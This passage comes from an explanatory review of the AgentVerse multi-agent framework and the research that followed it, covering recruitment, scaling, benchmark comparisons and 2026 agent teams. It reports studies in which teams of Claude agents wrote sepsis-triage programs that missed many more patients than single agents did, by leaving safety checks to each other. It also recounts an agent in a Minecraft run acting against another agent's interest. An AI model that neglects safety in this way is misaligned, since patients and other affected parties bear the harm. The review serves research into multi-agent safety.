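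Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed Claude runs with a rule that blocked checkout until the assistant had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the rule. The equivalent for AgentVerse would be to give Voyager the whole agreement, including Bob's promise to drop the wool, along with the assignment.

### Making one agent responsible for safety

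Agents may still leave a problem for someone else even when they have all the relevant information. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight coders running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

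The teams' programs caught fewer cases than those written by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and only 1 to 5 with two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A model's result on one task was therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies would behave on another.

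Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, discover that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure depends on labels from a language model that had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced how it labelled the transcripts. The same behaviours explained the gap less well on the recommender.

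Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. This is discouraging for AgentVerse's vertical structure, which relies on reviewers to catch mistakes. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents.

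AgentVerse's Minecraft groups had no safety lead. Each agent had its own assignment, and none was assigned to watch how the others carried out theirs. But a safety lead that only followed the discussion would not have protected Bob, because the discussion contained nothing to object to. The lead would have needed to see what Voyager was about to do and be able to stop it.

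## How later research used AgentVerse

Reused code is the strongest evidence of AgentVerse's influence. A hidden note on the repository's front page, preserved in Ecosyste.ms's copy, describes ChatEval as a team of referees implemented on AgentVerse. ChatEval's agents debate which of two texts is better. Chi-Min Chan, Weize Chen and Yusheng Su worked on both projects. ChatEval came out slightly before the AgentVerse paper in August 2023, and its referees' roles come from a configuration file, so it probably reused the simulation toolkit and not the recruiting loop.

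In June 2026 the software directory Meshkore listed the last activity on the public code as 9 September 2024. Ecosyste.ms lists four undated version tags, and the to-do list on the project's front page still includes documentation and a better memory for conversations. The project continues to attract interest on the code-hosting site GitHub, where the number of users who had bookmarked it with a star rose from 4,430 in March 2025 to 5,055 in June 2026. Stars don't measure use, however, and by 2025 one curated list had already filed AgentVerse under "Legacy & Inactive Projects".

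### AutoAgents and the feature tables

Within about a month of the AgentVerse paper, another group published a framework that also recruits agents automatically. *AutoAgents* (Guangyao Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) creates a team of experts for each task. A planner drafts the team and a plan that names the agent responsible for each step. Each expert gets a role, a goal, constraints and a selection of tools. One observer looks for missing or redundant team members, another looks for gaps in the plan, and the planner revises the team and the plan in response. AgentVerse has no check on the recruiter's choices until the evaluator comments at the end of a round.

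AutoAgents cites AgentVerse for generating agents automatically and for the ways agents can communicate. It also uses the term "vertical", but for a team leader who hands out different tasks, whereas AgentVerse uses it for a solver with reviewers. It describes AgentVerse's findings on roles as "parallel" to its own. AutoAgents runs on software from another framework, MetaGPT. Jie Fu, one of its authors, had also worked on ChatEval with Weize Chen and Su. The AutoAgents team clearly knew AgentVerse, but none of this shows that they got the idea of recruitment from it.

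Both papers compare frameworks feature by feature, and the choice of features affects which framework stands out. In AgentVerse's table, only AgentVerse and AutoAgents recruit experts. AutoAgents' table lists 13 frameworks, and six of them generate their own agents, including an epidemic simulator. AutoAgents stands out there because several agents discuss whom to recruit. The paper also claims two kinds of "refinement" for AutoAgents, in which an agent improves its own work or several agents improve it together, and marks AgentVerse as lacking both.

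Those crosses are hard to justify. Collaborative refinement in AutoAgents has agents speak in a fixed order until they agree or run out of turns, which is almost exactly AgentVerse's horizontal structure. Self-refinement draws on ReAct, and the tool-using experts in the conference version of AgentVerse are ReAct agents. The only real difference is that AutoAgents uses a committee to recruit its agents.

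### From four agents to a thousand

AgentVerse's benchmark experiments used at most four agents. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of using many more. Five of its ten authors had also worked on AgentVerse.

MacNet arranges agents in a network whose connections run one way and never form a loop. Each node has an actor, which produces or revises the work, and each connection has a critic, which tells the next actor what to improve. Only the work passes along the network, not the conversation behind it, so in the densest network the amount of text the last agent has to read grows in proportion to the number of nodes, $n$, rather than to $n^2$.

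The actor and critic resemble AgentVerse's solver and reviewer, but Qian and colleagues credit that division of labour to other research. They also left out AgentVerse's return to recruitment, because their network is fixed before the work starts. Their code is in ChatDev's repository, and their only demonstrable use of AgentVerse is as a system to compare with. All the methods below ran on GPT-3.5, and the scores are out of 100.

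| | General knowledge (MMLU) | Coding (HumanEval) | Software projects (SRDD) | Creative writing (CommonGen-Hard) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 35.4 | 61.0 | 72.2 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| AgentVerse | 29.8 | 72.6 | 75.9 | 54.0 | 58.1 |
| MacNet, chain | 66.3 | 37.2 | 80.6 | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| MacNet, random network | 68.8 | 52.4 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

AgentVerse had the best coding score of the ten methods in the MacNet paper. Its average score was lower than that of MacNet's default chain, but the difference was not statistically significant. MacNet's random network, made by deleting connections from the densest one, averaged seven points higher than AgentVerse.

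That lead depends entirely on MMLU, where CoT and AgentVerse barely beat random guessing. Those scores look wrong, because even the smaller Llama model did far better on MMLU with CoT in the 2025 re-test. Qian and colleagues may have run or marked the simpler methods incorrectly. Without MMLU, AgentVerse would average 67.5, ahead of the random network (64.0) and the chain (58.9) and about a point behind MacNet's two best layouts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that MacNet organises agents better.

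For the scaling experiment, Qian and colleagues increased the network from one node to 64. With every pair of nodes connected, 64 nodes have 2,016 connections, each with its own critic, for a total of 2,080 agents. Quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. They describe this with a logistic curve:

$$f(|\mathcal{V}|) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log|\mathcal{V}| - \alpha)}} + \delta$$

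Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of nodes, $\delta$ the starting level, $\gamma$ the total possible gain, $\alpha$ the point of fastest growth and $\beta$ its steepness. They call the pattern a "collaborative scaling law", which is a strong name for a curve with four adjustable parameters fitted to only seven network sizes. They suggest about 16 nodes as a reasonable choice.

AgentVerse did not scale in the same way. Qian and colleagues report that with more than thirty agents it often ran into "context explosion", in which the accumulated conversation becomes too much for the agents to handle. Half of them had worked on AgentVerse, so their account of its weakness is credible. They also gave simpler methods as many model calls as MacNet and found that majority voting added only 0.9%. In the 2025 re-test, however, voting kept improving with more computation. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a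 paper on groups of small models, still describes the research on scale as mixed.

### Recruiting agents that already exist

AgentVerse's first author changed how agents are recruited in his next framework, *Internet of Agents* (Chen, You and colleagues, 2025), which looks for agents that really differ from one another. The paper lists three faults in earlier frameworks, including AgentVerse. They accept only agents built for them, they run everything on one machine, and programmers fix most of the communication in advance. Six of the paper's ten authors had worked on AgentVerse.

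Internet of Agents works like a messaging app. Its agents can be written by different people and run on different computers. Each agent's owner registers it with a central server and describes what it can do. An agent with a task searches these descriptions, picks collaborators and opens a group chat. If one of them needs help with its part, it can open a smaller chat with agents it chooses. The language models, not the programmers, decide who speaks next and when to move from discussion to assigning tasks, pausing or concluding.

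This paper also has a feature table, in which AgentVerse gets only one tick, for forming teams automatically. None of the five other earlier frameworks gets that tick, so recruitment again distinguishes AgentVerse. AgentVerse gets a cross for "team expansion", even though Chen and colleagues had presented changing the group between rounds as one of its strengths. The cross is probably there because AgentVerse picks a new group for the next round and cannot add anyone to a discussion that has already started.

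The main experiments do not include AgentVerse, so they don't show whether Internet of Agents outperforms it. On GAIA, a test of research questions that require tools, Internet of Agents scored 40.0% and its closest rival, AutoGen, scored 39.4%, a difference of one question out of 165. The lead was clearer on 153 open-ended requests, where GPT-4 as judge rated Internet of Agents better in 53.6% of cases and AutoGen better in 20.9%.

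Another experiment tested whether agents benefit from having different knowledge. Two agents answered factual questions using Wikipedia and Google results. They got 61.0% right when each could search only one of the two sources, and 65.2% when each could search both. Differences between agents are useful when they add something the group would otherwise lack, but dividing the sources only reduced the information each agent could find.

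### Smaller gains at a higher price

Better models have also weakened the case for using groups of agents on benchmark questions. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with groups on 15 datasets. The frameworks they list include MetaGPT and ChatDev but not AgentVerse. For three frameworks, they compared the originally published gains, obtained with older OpenAI models, with their own results using Gemini 2.0 Flash.

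| Framework and benchmark | Older models: one agent → group (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash: one agent → group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | 67.0 → 87.7 | 90.2 → 93.2 |
| SelfCol, MBPP | 52.2 → 68.2 | 79.6 → 80.8 |
| MathDebate, GSM8K | 77 → 85 | 93.8 → 94.6 |

Some of the shrinkage is inevitable, because a group has little to correct when the model already gets 94% right. But the groups also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors. MetaGPT's share fell from 63% to 31%, SelfCol's from 33% to 6% and MathDebate's from 35% to 13%. However, different researchers ran the older and newer experiments.

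These results complicate Chen and colleagues' conclusion, based on GPT-4, that discussion helps once models can resist bad criticism. A stronger model may be harder to mislead, but it also makes fewer mistakes that another agent could catch. Gao and colleagues found that the single agent and the group were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of questions. With better models, both were right on more questions, while the number that only the group solved hardly changed.

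They also read cases in which the group lost, and two of the failures could easily occur in AgentVerse. In one, a reviewer listed so many unusual inputs that the programmer produced worse code. In the other, an agent solved a mathematics problem correctly, but a summariser reported only that the answers disagreed. In the next round, its own reasoning led the same agent to a wrong answer.

Groups also cost far more to run. Gao and colleagues counted tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate and that providers charge for. On HumanEval, a group used about five times as many input tokens and 3.5 times as many output tokens as a single agent. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, it used 220 times as many input tokens and 11 times as many output tokens. AIME is also where groups consistently did better, but this could be because they used much more computation rather than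 because they collaborated.

Gao and colleagues propose sending some requests to a single agent and others to a group. They report accuracy gains of 1.1–12% but give inconsistent figures for the savings, up to 20% in the abstract and up to 88.1% in the introduction. AgentVerse's existing evaluator could support such a scheme by judging a single agent's answer first, and the recruiter could assemble a group only if that answer failed.

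### Agent teams in 2026

Developers now use groups of agents for jobs much larger than benchmark questions. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents work on a shared codebase without active human supervision. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost $20,000 in total, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It can build the Linux operating system's kernel for three types of processor.

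In September 2026, dozens of agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that they took a little under two weeks and produced about six billion tokens. That is about ten million times as many as Gao and colleagues' groups wrote for a HumanEval problem, and would cost $240,000 at the current list price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 model. The agents worked from a shared plan that divided the proof into smaller theorems, each described in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse it.

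In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2026) report that 1,000 agents then reproduced the proof with general tools, a shared database and several layers of safety controls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a time of 30 hours, presumably for the same run.

This partly resembles AgentVerse's loop, since copies of one model divide up a goal, something checks their work, and rejected work needs another attempt. But the Fermat team wrote its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, while AgentVerse's evaluator for mathematics relied on its own judgement. The shared plan also lets agents look up the results they need instead of reading one long conversation, which caused problems in AgentVerse with more than thirty agents.

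These similarities are not evidence that Anthropic drew on AgentVerse. People divide up work and check it in almost any large project, so different teams could easily arrive at this approach independently.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but still stumble when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. AgentVerse's vertical structure is closer to the first arrangement. Its horizontal structure lacks a clear hierarchy, but its experts share a goal and usually work together only briefly.
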